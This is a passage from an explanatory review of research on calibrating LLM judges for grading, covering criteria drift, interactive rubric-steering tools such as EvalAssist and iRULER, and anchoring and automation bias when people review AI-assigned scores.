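| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
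| Alignment | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

EvalGen did better than SPADE on the product task and equally well on the medical task, with fewer tests on both. It used only 16 graded outputs per task, while SPADE had all the graded outputs. To catch negative product descriptions, SPADE wrote code that searched for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen had an LLM judge check that the text stayed positive.

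However, the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of them also graded the outputs, so the criteria probably suited the grades unusually well. The two tools also select tests differently, so human input may not explain the whole gain. The researchers fixed the grades beforehand, so the comparison does not measure drift.

The medical tests are more informative than chance, although their alignment of 0.48 is slightly below what random tests would score. Tests that failed half of all outputs at random would have a coverage of 0.5, a false failure rate of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.5. The medical tests fail bad outputs about three times as often as good ones. Their alignment is low because they miss two thirds of the bad outputs, and a harmonic mean is pulled strongly towards the lower of its two components.

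### What nine participants can show

After using EvalGen for up to 40 minutes, the participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the tests matched their grades. Their ratings were 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

Some tests also didn't match what participants meant by their criteria. Two participants wanted no hashtags, and both received a test that looked for the "#" character. The test worked for the one who wanted "Nike" listed without the symbol, but not for the one who wanted to exclude any entity that came from a hashtag. More grading couldn't fix this, because all the candidate tests had the same fault.

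The study shows that experienced people can change their criteria within an hour, but not how often this happens or how many grades it affects. The participants had answered a post about validating automated evaluators, so they may have been unusually willing to question their criteria. The study also had no comparison group that thought about the criteria without grading, so EvalGen's suggestions may have prompted some of the changes.

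The models are also old. A current model would probably write better tests, and its outputs might contain fewer of the borderline cases that make people reconsider. But a person would still have to decide between "all" and "most".

### Why agreement with old grades can mislead

Criteria drift leads to an argument against trusting stored corrections:

1. To correct a scorer, a person needs a standard by which its score is wrong.
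2. Grading changes that standard.
3. Corrections from before the change then record a standard that the person has abandoned.
4. So a scorer can agree more and more with the stored corrections while moving away from what the person now wants.

The first premise is hard to deny, although people can often recognise a wrong score before they can state the rule it breaks. The second is true of some people some of the time. The third applies only to cases that the old and new standards treat differently. For example, an essay that explains every quotation, or none, gets the same grade whether the teacher requires students to explain all their quotations or most of them.

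Suppose the teacher has stored 200 pass-or-fail grades and would now reverse 60 of them. After steering, the judge matches more of the stored grades in both groups:

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among the 140 grades she still accepts | 130 | 135 |
| Matches among the 60 grades she would reverse | 20 | 50 |
| Agreement with the stored grades | 150 of 200 (75%) | 185 of 200 (92.5%) |
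| Agreement with her current standard | 170 of 200 (85%) | 145 of 200 (72.5%) |

On the 60 outdated grades, every match with the record is an error by her current standard. If steering adds *a* matches among the valid grades and *b* among the outdated ones, agreement with the record changes by *a* + *b* and agreement with her current standard changes by *a* − *b*. When *b* is larger than the absolute value of *a*, agreement with the record rises while agreement with her current standard falls. Testing on held-out essays won't reveal the problem if she graded them in the same week as the others.

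Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, looked for this effect with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated six AI-generated research ideas and one idea from a published paper. Usually about three weeks later, they rated another selection of six AI ideas and the same published idea, which they had not been told to expect. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted an LLM judge to the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas.

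The newly chosen ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but the score for the published idea rose by 0.44, even though the idea hadn't changed. After the researchers subtracted the change in each person's score for the published idea, the newly chosen ideas scored 0.16 points lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

This result fits the argument but doesn't establish it. The rise of 0.44 could be due to chance (its interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01), and the corrected result is compatible with a modest real gain. The importance people gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria didn't change detectably either. Participants couldn't add criteria, so the study could hardly have found the kind of drift EvalGen's users showed.

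However, the ratings were inconsistent. The intraclass correlation between a person's two ratings of the same idea was 0.59, and a single rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could confidently attribute the change to more than measurement error. The study provides stronger evidence that a single round of grades is unreliable than that standards move in a particular direction.

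### Whether criteria settle

Drift may simply be learning that stops once the teacher has seen enough essays. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) offers a little support for this. Eight experts used a tool that derives criteria from the texts themselves, and they checked the criteria early on but rarely returned to them. However, each expert worked for only about 40 minutes, and many wanted to edit the definitions of criteria, which the tool didn't allow.

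Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria in their study, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to a court, where judges keep facing new cases with questions that earlier rulings left open. Both views may be partly right. A teacher could settle on criteria for one class, then change them when the next class makes different mistakes.

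Even if a teacher's criteria settle after forty essays, her earlier corrections remain in the AI judge's prompt or training data until someone removes them. The later standard also isn't always better. The move from "all" to "most" may reflect a better understanding of what makes a list useful, or people may have gotten used to a model that couldn't do what they asked. A teacher who reads a hundred weak essays could lower her expectations in the same way.

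### Regrading and dated rubrics

Another reply is that good records solve the problem. The teacher can date each version of her rubric and record which version she used for each grade. When she changes "all quotations" to "most quotations", she needs to regrade only the essays that explain some quotations but not all. Structured labelling helps people refine a concept as they work, and Kulesza and colleagues found that people labelled more consistently with it than with ordinary labelling.

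Testing organisations have a similar routine called trend scoring. When they reuse a question, current raters rescore some of the old answers, which shows whether the raters have become stricter or more lenient (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022, *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*). The sample can contain equal numbers of answers from each score level or follow the original distribution of scores (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025, *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*). Equal numbers would help the teacher check whether her standard for a 1 has changed, even if she rarely gives that grade. Following the original distribution would better show how much the class's average has changed.

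These methods can manage drift, but they take time, and the teacher must still decide how to treat students whose essays she has already returned. She should raise the earlier grades if she relaxes the rule halfway through, but students who followed the published rubric can fairly object if she tightens it.

The judge may also fail to follow the new version of the rubric. In an experiment with 1,000 medical conversations, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept each conversation and reply the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8 percent of verdicts reversed in the tests with the model Gemma, and 32.2 percent in those with LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria and people checked them, but some may still have been faulty. Even so, the teacher can't assume that the judge will follow a revised rubric, so she has to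 test the judge on essays she has regraded.

### Trained raters and fixed rubrics

Large testing programmes seem to have much less trouble with changing standards. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes research published in 2019 on trained raters. Their scoring was stable in mathematics, but in essays they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on students' results was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

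This is good evidence that training and a fixed rubric can keep totals steady, but steady totals can hide changes in the criteria. If a rater becomes one point stricter on organisation and one point more lenient on language, the total stays the same even though the rater's standards have changed. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) therefore looks for subtler changes, such as a rater using one score level differently, and tests its method on a 2002 Advanced Placement English exam. Comparing raters with each other isn't enough, because two raters who become more lenient together still agree.

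Trained raters apply someone else's rubric, so any drift from it counts as an error, whereas the teacher has authority over her own rubric and may improve it by changing it. The person who defined the programme's score levels did so before the raters started, and may have shifted criteria while reading sample answers. The teacher could likewise grade thirty varied essays and settle her rubric before she starts correcting the judge. That should reduce drift, although an unfamiliar kind of essay could still make her reconsider.

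### Whose standard should count

Competent graders may hold different standards, even if each grader's standard stays fixed. Some apparent disagreements disappear when graders can give more than one answer. Suppose ten people must call a comment either toxic or not toxic, and three choose "toxic". Some or all of the other seven may have thought both answers reasonable, so the share who would accept "toxic" could be anywhere from 30 to 100 percent. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the true share, even if nobody makes a mistake. They recommend asking graders for every answer they consider reasonable or adding an option such as "maybe".

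This affects which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested five models from 2024 or earlier on comments that people had rated for toxicity. Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with the majority's forced choices. But when they assumed that 30 percent of the raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", Claude made the same decision to allow or block a comment as the raters would have made only 55 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for Mistral Small. If the share who would also have accepted "toxic" was 20 percent or less, Claude was the better choice. Nobody had measured that share, so the existing ratings weren't enough to determine which judge to use.

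In essay grading, a 3 and a 4 may both be defensible, and an AI judge that gives either score doesn't need correcting. But if one grader insists on a 2 and another on a 4, the school has to decide how to score the essay. Averaging gives it a 3, which neither grader thinks it deserves. Using the score of whichever grader happens to read the essay makes the result depend on luck.

A panel of AI judges doesn't provide a neutral standard either. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five AI judges with three people on questions about culture. On answer quality, agreement between the judges and the people was 88 percent as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was only 58 and 66 percent as high. Huynh and colleagues likewise found that AI judges usually matched experts best where the experts agreed with one another.

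Whoever is responsible for the grade should make the decision. In a teacher's own class, that is normally the teacher, who should stay within the rubric she gave her students. In a shared exam, the exam board should decide, because students who never met the graders need the same rule. The board also has to apply its decision to everyone. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* describes a common arrangement in which only some papers get a second reader. If the board resolves disagreements on those papers alone, two students with identical answers can get different scores because only one had a second reader. The board can avoid this by using the disputed papers to clarify the rubric, then rescoring every paper the clarification affects.

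## What people gain from adjusting a scorer interactively

Suppose the teacher rewrites the rubric's line on evidence, reruns the judge, reads its reasons, and repeats this until she is satisfied. The judge's scores may now be closer to the ones she would give, her students may write better essays with its feedback, and she may have a clearer idea of her own criteria. Or she may have gained only a greater feeling of control.

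Each of these gains needs its own test. Comparing the scores with hers on held-out essays shows whether they have moved closer to hers. Someone other than the judge has to mark the students' essays to show whether they have improved. If her criteria are clearer, she should grade more consistently, or a colleague who reads them should grade more like her. Asking her how she feels tests only the last gain.

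Besides EvalGen, researchers have built several programs that let people adjust an LLM judge interactively. *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with eight practitioners as they tried EvaluLLM, which picks the better of two outputs using criteria the user writes in plain words. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 15 practitioners wrote and revised criteria in a related program, EvalAssist. *MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper, describes a study of six people that was done to design a tool that suggests criteria. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) reports two controlled experiments and a small trial of a program that gives feedback on both essays and rubrics.

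| Study | People | Scores closer to the person's | Better work | Clearer criteria | Sense of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvaluLLM | 8 | Not measured | Not measured | Interviews | Not measured |
| EvalAssist | 15 | Agreement on outputs already seen | Not measured | Record of edits | Trust and preferences only |
| MetricMate, design study | 6 | Not measured | Not measured | Interviews | Not measured |
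| iRULER, revising essays | 48 | Not measured | AI scores, checked by two experts | Not measured | Users' ratings |
| iRULER, writing rubrics | 36 | Not measured | Not measured | AI scores of the rubrics | Users' ratings |
| iRULER, both tasks together | 6 | Not measured | AI scores | Users' comments | Not measured |

None of these studies reports testing an adjusted judge on cases that its user hadn't already seen.

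### Whether the scores come closer

Firmer evidence that people can steer a scorer this way comes from before LLM judges. In 2015, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues described a program called EluciDebug in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. It sorted messages by topic, hockey or baseball, and displayed the words behind each decision along with their weights. Users could add words, remove them or change the weights. A simple classifier of this kind multiplies the evidence from each word:

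odds of hockey = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each word's *r* is how many times more common the word is in hockey messages than in baseball messages. Suppose the prior odds are even and "goalie", with *r* = 3, is the only word in a message that favors either sport. The odds of hockey are then 3 to 1. If the user raises *r* to 9, the odds become 9 to 1. The odds also triple for every other message that contains "goalie" once.

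Kulesza and colleagues compared EluciDebug with a version that had no explanations and let people correct it only by labelling messages. People with the explanations understood the classifier 52 percent better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The weights on their screen were the ones the classifier used, so changing a weight was certain to change the result. But an LLM judge's explanation is only more text from the model, so a teacher can correct it and still get the same score.

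In EvalAssist, the user writes a criterion and enters the result she expects for each output. The program then shows the judge's verdict and a short explanation next to her expectation. Participants worked on article summaries, invitations to an office party and answers to staff questions. They did each kind of task twice, once scoring outputs singly and once comparing them in pairs, and stopped each task when they were satisfied. The 90 tasks took only 131 runs of the judge, and single scoring took 0.72 more runs per task than pairwise comparison. That is roughly 1.8 runs per task for single scoring and 1.1 for pairs, so people comparing pairs nearly always accepted the first result.

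Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that people and the AI judge agreed more when they scored outputs one at a time. But their analysis reports only one difference in agreement, a borderline one between kinds of task (p = 0.08).

Agreement is also an ambiguous measure here, because participants could reach it without improving the judge. Some switched to another model, which accounted for 18 percent of the changes in single scoring. Others changed the results they had said they expected, especially after reading the judge's explanation. One participant found the judge more accurate than they were at applying their own criterion, which may be true, since a judge can catch a detail that a tired reader misses. But if the teacher expected a 2 and changes her expectation to a 4 after reading a persuasive explanation from the judge, agreement rises even though the judge hasn't changed.

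The teacher can prevent this by recording her grades before she sees the judge's. Pan and colleagues suggest a similar step for EvaluLLM, where users would review a sample before the program shows its results. They suggested it to make feedback faster, but it would also keep the judge's results from influencing the grades used to check them.

### Whether people do better work

Students may write better with a judge's feedback even if nobody has adjusted the judge. Bai and colleagues measured this in iRULER's largest experiment, where everyone worked with a fixed scoring method. The program has GPT-4.1 choose a level for each criterion in a rubric and then calculates

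overall score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / L

Each *s* is a level from 1 to *L*, and the weights *w* add up to 100. With *L* = 5, weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, and levels of 3, 2, 3 and 3, the score is 56. The user can click on a level to see why the draft did or didn't reach it. She can also request edits aimed at a higher level, then accept or reject each one.

The participants were 48 university students, each of whom revised two argumentative essays of about 200 words. One group saw an overall score and a general comment. Another saw the rubric with a score for each criterion, but no reasons for the scores. Both of these groups could ask a chatbot for revisions. The remaining students used iRULER. The table shows how many points the essays gained out of 100 according to two AI scoring methods, and how helpful the students found the feedback on a scale from −3 to 3:

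| Feedback | Gain, scored without the rubric | Gain, scored with the rubric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and comment | 16.1 | 16.2 | 1.5 |
| Read-only rubric | 19.2 | 23.8 | 1.7 |
| iRULER | 26.7 | 30.8 | 2.3 |

iRULER did significantly better than the score and comment by both methods. Its advantage over the read-only rubric was significant only when the scoring method didn't use the rubric, so some of the benefit may come simply from seeing the criteria.

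The researchers who built the scoring method also developed the program that helped students raise their scores. They used the same kind of AI scoring to give feedback and to measure the results, which risks over-optimisation. Bai and colleagues therefore had two English tutors mark 96 of the essays without knowing about the different kinds of feedback. The tutors' total scores agreed with the rubric-based AI scores at a QWK of 0.88, and with the AI scores that didn't use the rubric at 0.76.

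The figures of 0.76 and 0.88 come from two different scoring methods, so they don't show that anyone's corrections raised a judge's agreement. The tutors used the same rubric as the rubric-based method, which probably helped that method match them. On 640 other essays with existing expert scores, the rubric-based method's QWK was 0.68. Even on the essays the tutors scored, agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, so a student could trust the total score more than advice to work on a particular criterion, such as content.

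The experiment's more interesting result comes from two essays that students revised without AI, one before and one after using their assigned feedback. Students who used iRULER gained 9.7 points more from their second revision than from their first, compared with 4.2 points more for students who had seen a score and comment. iRULER couldn't write any edits for them during the second revision, so they seem to have learned something. Both revisions took place within the same hour and on the same topic, so the experiment doesn't show whether students still knew it a week later.

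### Whether people understand their own criteria better

People often find it easier to recognise bad work than to say what is wrong with it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked participants to imagine they were engineers responsible for a hospital chatbot, gave them 50 exchanges with patients and had them list criteria for good replies. Participants could pick out bad replies but struggled to explain why they were bad. One stopped at a reply containing "it sucks" and could only say that replies shouldn't be like that. Participants also disagreed about what was bad. Two took opening small talk as a sign of empathy, while another wanted the chatbot to get to the point.

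MetricMate lets users drag good and bad examples into groups, then suggests criteria that might explain the grouping. It can also break a broad criterion such as friendliness into smaller checks, for instance whether the reply includes a greeting. This may help the teacher put into words a criterion she already has in mind. But if all her weak essays are short and also give little evidence, the program might suggest a length rule, and she could accept it because it seems plausible, even though it isn't the criterion she meant.

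The EvaluLLM interviews suggest why seeing examples matters. One participant had trouble because the program required criteria before it showed any output, and another found it hard to define, even for themselves, what makes a headline good. Participants wanted templates to start from and several rounds of revision. These comments give reasons to build such a tool, but they don't measure what people gain from using one.

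EvalAssist found that in single scoring, 37 percent of people's changes made the definition of a criterion more specific. To write the criterion for a party invitation, participants had to decide what "inclusive" meant. Some wanted the invitation to name many holidays, others wanted it to avoid naming any culture, and one took inclusion to mean affordability and set a $40 limit on gifts. However, some criteria became too narrow to use on other texts. For example, a rule that a summary must give the price of a dress works for an article about an auction but would fail every good summary of an election report.

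iRULER's second experiment tested whether feedback improves rubrics. Bai and colleagues had 36 people each write two rubrics from scratch, one for advertisements on social media and one for student speeches. An AI judge then scored the rubrics using a "rubric of rubrics", which asks whether the criteria suit the task, whether the levels differ clearly and whether the wording is descriptive. Rubrics written with iRULER averaged 86.3 out of 100, compared with 79.7 for people who saw only scores and 78.4 for those who saw a score and a comment.

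This gain is in the quality of people's rubrics, as scored by the AI judge. The tutors marked only essays, so no expert checked these scores. The experiment also didn't test whether the rubrics expressed what users wanted. iRULER can replace a draft with its own suggested rubric at a single click, so a user could get a high score without thinking harder about what makes a good speech. Han and Kim found with news summaries that rewriting a rubric can make AI judges agree more with each other without any detectable gain in agreement with people.

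Better evidence of clearer thinking comes from the trial in which six people wrote a rubric, applied it to a text and then revised both. One noticed that the judge was marking grammar under organisation and narrowed that criterion to structure. Another said that using the rubric straight away exposed its flaws, but found it overwhelming to evaluate the rubric and the essay at the same time.

The average writing score in this trial rose by 10.5 points from the first round to the last. But participants were changing both the rubric and the text, and either change could raise the score. For instance, an essay at the lowest level on every criterion scores 20 points on a five-level rubric and 33 on a three-level one, so a student could gain 13 points by deleting two levels and leaving the essay unchanged.

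### Trust and the feeling of control

iRULER's users might be expected to feel more in control than people who can only read their scores. Bai and colleagues write in their introduction that they did, but neither experiment found a significant difference. The ratings were highest for iRULER, and with 12 or 16 people per group and a strict significance threshold of 0.002, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Still, the students wrote better essays, and the experiment can't show that they felt any more in charge.

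Earlier work on interactive machine learning found that correcting a system can even make people trust it less. In a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, people gave feedback to a simulated program that detected objects in images. Giving feedback lowered their trust in the program and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the program improved in response. Looking for mistakes may make people remember them better than the many correct answers. People may have trusted the program too much at first, so the drop in trust isn't necessarily bad, but it was a poor guide to whether their feedback had worked.

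People can also expect a model to improve when nobody has set it up to do so. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that varied explanations and feedback. When the model was poor, participants found explanations frustrating if they couldn't respond with corrections. Yet they expected the model to correct itself whether or not they had given feedback. A teacher who comments on the judge's mistakes may similarly assume that it is learning from the comments, even if the software only stores them.

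Some of EvalAssist's users seem to have had the same problem. They wrote instructions and examples into their criteria without knowing how the program would pass them to the judge, and Ashktorab and colleagues warn that the examples may have gone unused. Being able to type whatever they wanted would feel like control even if the text didn't affect the scores.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) suggests that people need little control over an algorithm to feel satisfied. Participants were paid to forecast students' scores on a standardised test, and could rely on their own forecasts or on an algorithm they knew was imperfect. They were considerably more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the permitted adjustment mattered little. People were about as willing to use it with a limit of 2 percentile points as with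 a limit of 10. In a further experiment, people who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process.

If the algorithm's forecast for a student is off by 15 points, a 2-point adjustment leaves an error of at least 13. People therefore seem to have wanted some say over the forecast more than the power to correct it. They could override the algorithm slightly but could not steer it, because their adjustments left the algorithm unchanged.

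The adjustments were still useful. The algorithm forecast better than the participants did, so people who used it because they could adjust it performed better. If a school wants its staff to adopt an accurate forecasting tool, letting them adjust its forecasts slightly may help. But that argument depends on the tool being more accurate than its users when judged against an outside measure, such as students' later test scores. Essay grades have no such measure. If the AI judge gives a 4 to an essay that deserves a 2 under the teacher's rubric, letting the teacher change the grade by half a point may make her more willing to use the judge, but the grade will still be wrong.

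Adjusting an algorithm made people more willing to use it in one study, while giving feedback lowered their trust in the system in another. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants changed their own forecasts directly and had money at stake, while Honeycutt and colleagues' participants pointed out errors to a system that might or might not respond. In both cases, though, people's reactions depended little on how much they had changed the results. A user may therefore be satisfied with almost no control, or dissatisfied after improving the system. A school can learn from a satisfaction survey whether teachers will use the judge, but not whether they can correct it.

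Working in a team widens the gap between being consulted about a scorer and controlling it. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had evaluated language models in teams, half of them from the same project. Subject experts often supplied requirements, but developers or project leaders usually decided which ones the judge would apply. One team kept only the requirements it thought the model could score correctly. An expert on that team could have contributed to every meeting and still found her main criterion missing from the judge. In response, Chiang and colleagues built a program that stores each proposed edit and the discussion behind it, which would at least let her see who dropped the criterion.

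### What short sessions can't show

Small interview studies are good at finding common problems but can miss rarer ones. If a problem affects one user in ten, there is a 53 percent chance that none of six participants will have it and a 21 percent chance that none of fifteen will. EvalAssist's participants worked for the company that made it, and some had used it before, while iRULER's were mostly students in their twenties, so neither group was typical of teachers. People may also judge a tool more favorably when its makers are watching.

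Some benefits might grow with practice, while others might disappear once the program stops being new. A teacher who revises a criterion for an hour hasn't yet used it on next month's essays, grown tired of the interface or had to defend a grade to a parent. Her criteria could also drift, so an AI judge that suits her today could be wrong by the end of term.

Testing on cases that the user has already seen is a more basic problem, and recruiting more people wouldn't solve it. Suppose the teacher has four essays on her screen, each of which she would pass or fail, and the judge is no better than a coin toss. It has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four of her verdicts. If she tries ten wordings of the rubric and each one amounts to a new set of coin tosses, the chance that at least one matches all four is

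1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

She would then have an almost even chance of finding a wording that appears to work perfectly. Real judges are more accurate than coin flips, and EvalAssist's users usually stopped after one or two runs, so such luck probably explains little of their agreement. But they would be misled in the same way if they wrote criteria around particular texts or changed their expectations to match the judge.

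A better study would have teachers grade sixty essays before seeing any automated scores. They would use thirty to adjust the scorer and keep the other thirty for testing. A second group would do the same with a scorer that looks identical but ignores their adjustments. If both groups felt equally in control, but only the first group's scorer moved closer to their grades on the test essays, the study would have separated actual control from the feeling of control. Having the teachers regrade some of the essays a month later would show whether their own grading was consistent.

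## Reviewing a score after the machine has given it

After the teacher adjusts her judge, she still has to review the scores it produces. In many grading tools, the score is already on the screen when she opens the essay, and she either accepts it or changes it. Seeing the score can affect whether she notices a mistake in it, although looking for mistakes seems easier than grading the essay herself. She might leave a wrong score in place (undercorrection) or change a right one (overcorrection).

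### Three ways to accept the same error

Suppose the teacher would give the essay full of quotations a 2 if she graded it on her own, but she leaves the judge's 4 in place. There are at least three possible explanations.

Anchoring is the pull of a value seen first on a person's own later judgment. The teacher starts at 4, looks for reasons to go lower, and stops too soon. A simple model is

final score = own score + w × (displayed score − own score)

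where *w* is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. If *w* is 0.5, she ends up at 3. If it is 0.8, she ends up at 3.6, which rounds to 4.

Automation bias, by contrast, is accepting automated output too readily. The teacher sees that the student never explains the quotations, but she discounts this evidence and assumes that the judge's score reflects some merit she missed.

She may also want to save effort. She is sure the essay deserves a 2, but changing the score opens a box for entering a reason, and she has forty essays left.

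The grade book shows a 4 in all three cases, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right, but each calls for a different remedy. Hiding the score until she has graded the essay prevents anchoring, telling her how often the judge is wrong may reduce automation bias, and making acceptance as laborious as correction means she saves no effort by accepting. The explanations also overlap. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias.

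If the judge is usually right and the teacher is unsure, she should give its score some weight. Moving towards the score is a bias only when she gives it more weight than the judge's record justifies.

### Checking figures from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effort explanation on 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a suggested answer, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong and how.

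Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the other half only had to click. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 pay, by finishing among the most accurate 10 percent. The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions. They also had survey answers about attitudes to AI from 1,230 of the workers, collected at least a week earlier.

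| What differed | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers had to supply the right figure | More | Fewer | 68% against 66% |
| First three suggestions were wrong | No clear difference | Slightly more, perhaps by chance | No clear difference |
| Workers could earn a bonus | No clear difference | Slightly more | No clear difference |
| Workers viewed AI more favourably | More | Fewer | Lower |

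Requiring workers to supply the right figure made them object less often, as the effort explanation predicts, but the paper calls this only "a weak tendency". Accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (p = 0.028), though the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics and time spent. Objecting less often doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, because a worker who accepts one more wrong figure but also leaves one more right figure alone still gets the same number right out of seven. Bengio and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of automation bias and mention only the wrong suggestions that people accepted.

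Attitudes to AI mattered more. Workers who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after the regression adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The sceptics caught more errors but also changed more correct figures. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read. More than half of the workers had not taken the survey, and they performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

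How often workers caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on anything the researchers varied in the task. Workers caught 82 percent of figures with typos, such as two digits mixed up, and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the rules about which emissions count, they caught only 31 percent. On one table the suggestion was right, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21 percent of workers judged it correctly. A teacher might likewise spot a total that doesn't add up but miss a score of 4 based on a misreading of the evidence criterion.

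These workers may have misunderstood the rules rather than trusted the suggestions. All of them saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of their mistakes they would have made without them.

### Reviewing suggested labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, included people who worked without AI suggestions. They had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations by theme. The main set contained 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about vaccines and the pandemic, with 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

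One group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw labels from GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Another group saw a plain list of labels from Llama 3.1 70B.

The suggestions saved no time. People without them took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, and people with them took between 66 and 91. Some of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People with suggestions also felt more confident, although they did no better on questions that checked whether they understood the task.

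The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's rose from 40 percent without suggestions to between 81 and 87 percent with them, depending on the format. It was high whether or not the list mentioned AI, which fits anchoring better than a special trust in machines, though people may have guessed where the labels came from. Their slower pace also gives no sign that they were trying to save effort.

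Giving people GPT-4's output could change a study's conclusions. People working alone found only four excerpts in which someone had based a vaccination decision on data. With GPT-4's plain list, they found 19, as many as for the wish to get back to normal.

### Testing a model on labels it influenced

Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of labels to test the models, and measured the result with F1. For any one label, let *M* be the number of excerpts to which the model gave it, *H* the number to which people gave it, and *B* the number to which both did. Precision is the share of the model's labels that people also gave, B/M. Recall is the share of people's labels that the model also gave, B/H. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

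F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2B / (M + H)

Suppose the model gives a label to 20 excerpts and people working alone give it to 10, with 5 in common. F1 is then 10/30, or 0.33. If people see the model's suggestions and accept 10 more of them, they have given the label to 20 excerpts, 15 of them in common with the model. F1 rises to 30/40, or 0.75, even though the model's answers haven't changed.

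The real increases were nearly as large. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's average F1 at 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone, and at 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest gain on a single label was GPT-4's rise from 0.20 to 0.76 on health education and support. People working alone had given that label to only 13 excerpts, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

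The test is circular because the model's suggestions influenced the labels it was scored against. The suggestions may also have improved those labels, since the task was subjective, people working alone often disagreed, and the suggestions may have included themes they had overlooked. But F1 would rise whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse, so the increase can't show which happened. Adding more reviewers wouldn't show it either, because they would all see the same suggestions.

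### Showing the system's assessment first

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the timing of the machine's answer matters. In the study, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt in each as low, medium or high. Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system also assessed each case, and its assessment fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

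One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, then confirmed or changed that assessment. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment first, then gave their own judgment.

| Share of people who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgment, AI right (both cases) | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Decision with the AI's wrong assessment on screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

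Seeing the AI's judgment first made people much less accurate when it was wrong and much more accurate when it was right. In a second experiment with clearer evidence, 260 people rated guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had seen the AI's judgment first gave an average rating of 28.2, compared with 18.1 for people who made their own judgment before seeing it.

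But judging first gave little protection once people saw the wrong assessment. In the first experiment, the share who were right fell from 66.2 to 43.2 percent, not significantly better than the 34.2 percent in the other group. These people had already formed a view, so anchoring on the first value they saw can't easily explain the drop. They may have deferred to the AI, or reasonably given some weight to a system that had been right twice.

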